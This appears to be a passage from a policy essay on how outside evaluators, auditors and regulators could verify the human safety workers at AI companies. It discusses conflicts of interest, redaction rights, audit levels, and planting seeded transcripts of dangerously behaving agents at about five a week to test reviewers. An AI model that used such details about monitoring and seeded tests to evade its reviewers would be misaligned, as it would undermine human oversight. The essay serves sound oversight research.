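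Critics disagree about which of the evaluators' ties are a problem. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. People who think evaluators are too friendly with AI companies and people who think evaluators exaggerate the danger may both distrust the same evaluator's report.

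Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may find it difficult to avoid such dependence because it helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and so benefits when clients believe that models are safe. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, though Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

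Publication rights matter as much as money. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but according to EconoTimes, it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. METR addressed this problem in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by stating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A similar statement about safety workers would let readers know whether a company had hidden a poor score, without revealing which threats its reviewers miss.

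Auditing proposals would make this work more formal. *The Launch of AVERI*, by Miles Brundage, introduces the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a think tank that promotes outside audits of leading AI companies, designs rules for them, and is working out how to make them effective and universal. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that AVERI's $7.5 million in funding includes money from AI company employees. Brundage says these employees want more accountability.

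*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited length to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for advanced AI in general, and recommends that audits cover how companies make safety decisions as well as the models they release. A short audit could check credentials and compare caseloads with payroll, but it would usually be too short for a seeded test with cases planted at a realistic frequency.

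Regulators have a legal right to information, so they depend less on a company's goodwill, but they need enough staff to use that information. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposed US framework that would require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

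| Verifier | Access | Independence | Competence to judge safety workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR as an outside reviewer | What the company supplies | Social ties to AI companies' staff | Strong on models and monitoring |
| Embedded evaluators | Like an employee's, but perhaps not at vendors | Company can end the arrangement | Strong on models; could watch reviewers at work |
| Auditors under AVERI's plan | Extensive, if companies agree or the law requires it | Depends on who pays and chooses them | Would need experts in each kind of safety work |
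| Fairwork | Labour platforms, not AI companies' systems | University research project | Strong on pay and conditions, not on detecting danger |
| Regulators | Legal powers to demand records | Least dependent on the company | Limited by their own staffing |

No single verifier in the table could do everything. Fairwork would be well placed to interview raters and test complaint channels, while METR could plant realistic transcripts of agents behaving dangerously. A regulator could require both checks and receive the full results. Verifiers should also disclose their own qualifications. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The expertise rules in the EU's code of practice don't cover people who evaluate human reviewers.

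### How far anyone has got

Outsiders have tested the systems that safety workers use more than they have tested the workers. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo's tests at OpenAI and Anthropic also covered automated monitors, and Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published equivalent for the people who use them.

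Content moderators on very large platforms may have come closest to having their work checked by outsiders, because the Digital Services Act requires annual audits of those platforms. But an auditor can confirm that a platform has published its moderators' qualifications and training without finding out how often the moderators' decisions are right.

Evaluators or auditors may have examined safety workers privately. If they haven't, METR's team at Anthropic could start by testing the people who read flagged transcripts of internal agent activity. These reviewers read about 50 transcripts a week, so planting five a week would yield 60 test items in 12 weeks. Reaching 385 items would take about a year and a half, and by then the staff, the instructions and the models they watch would probably have changed.
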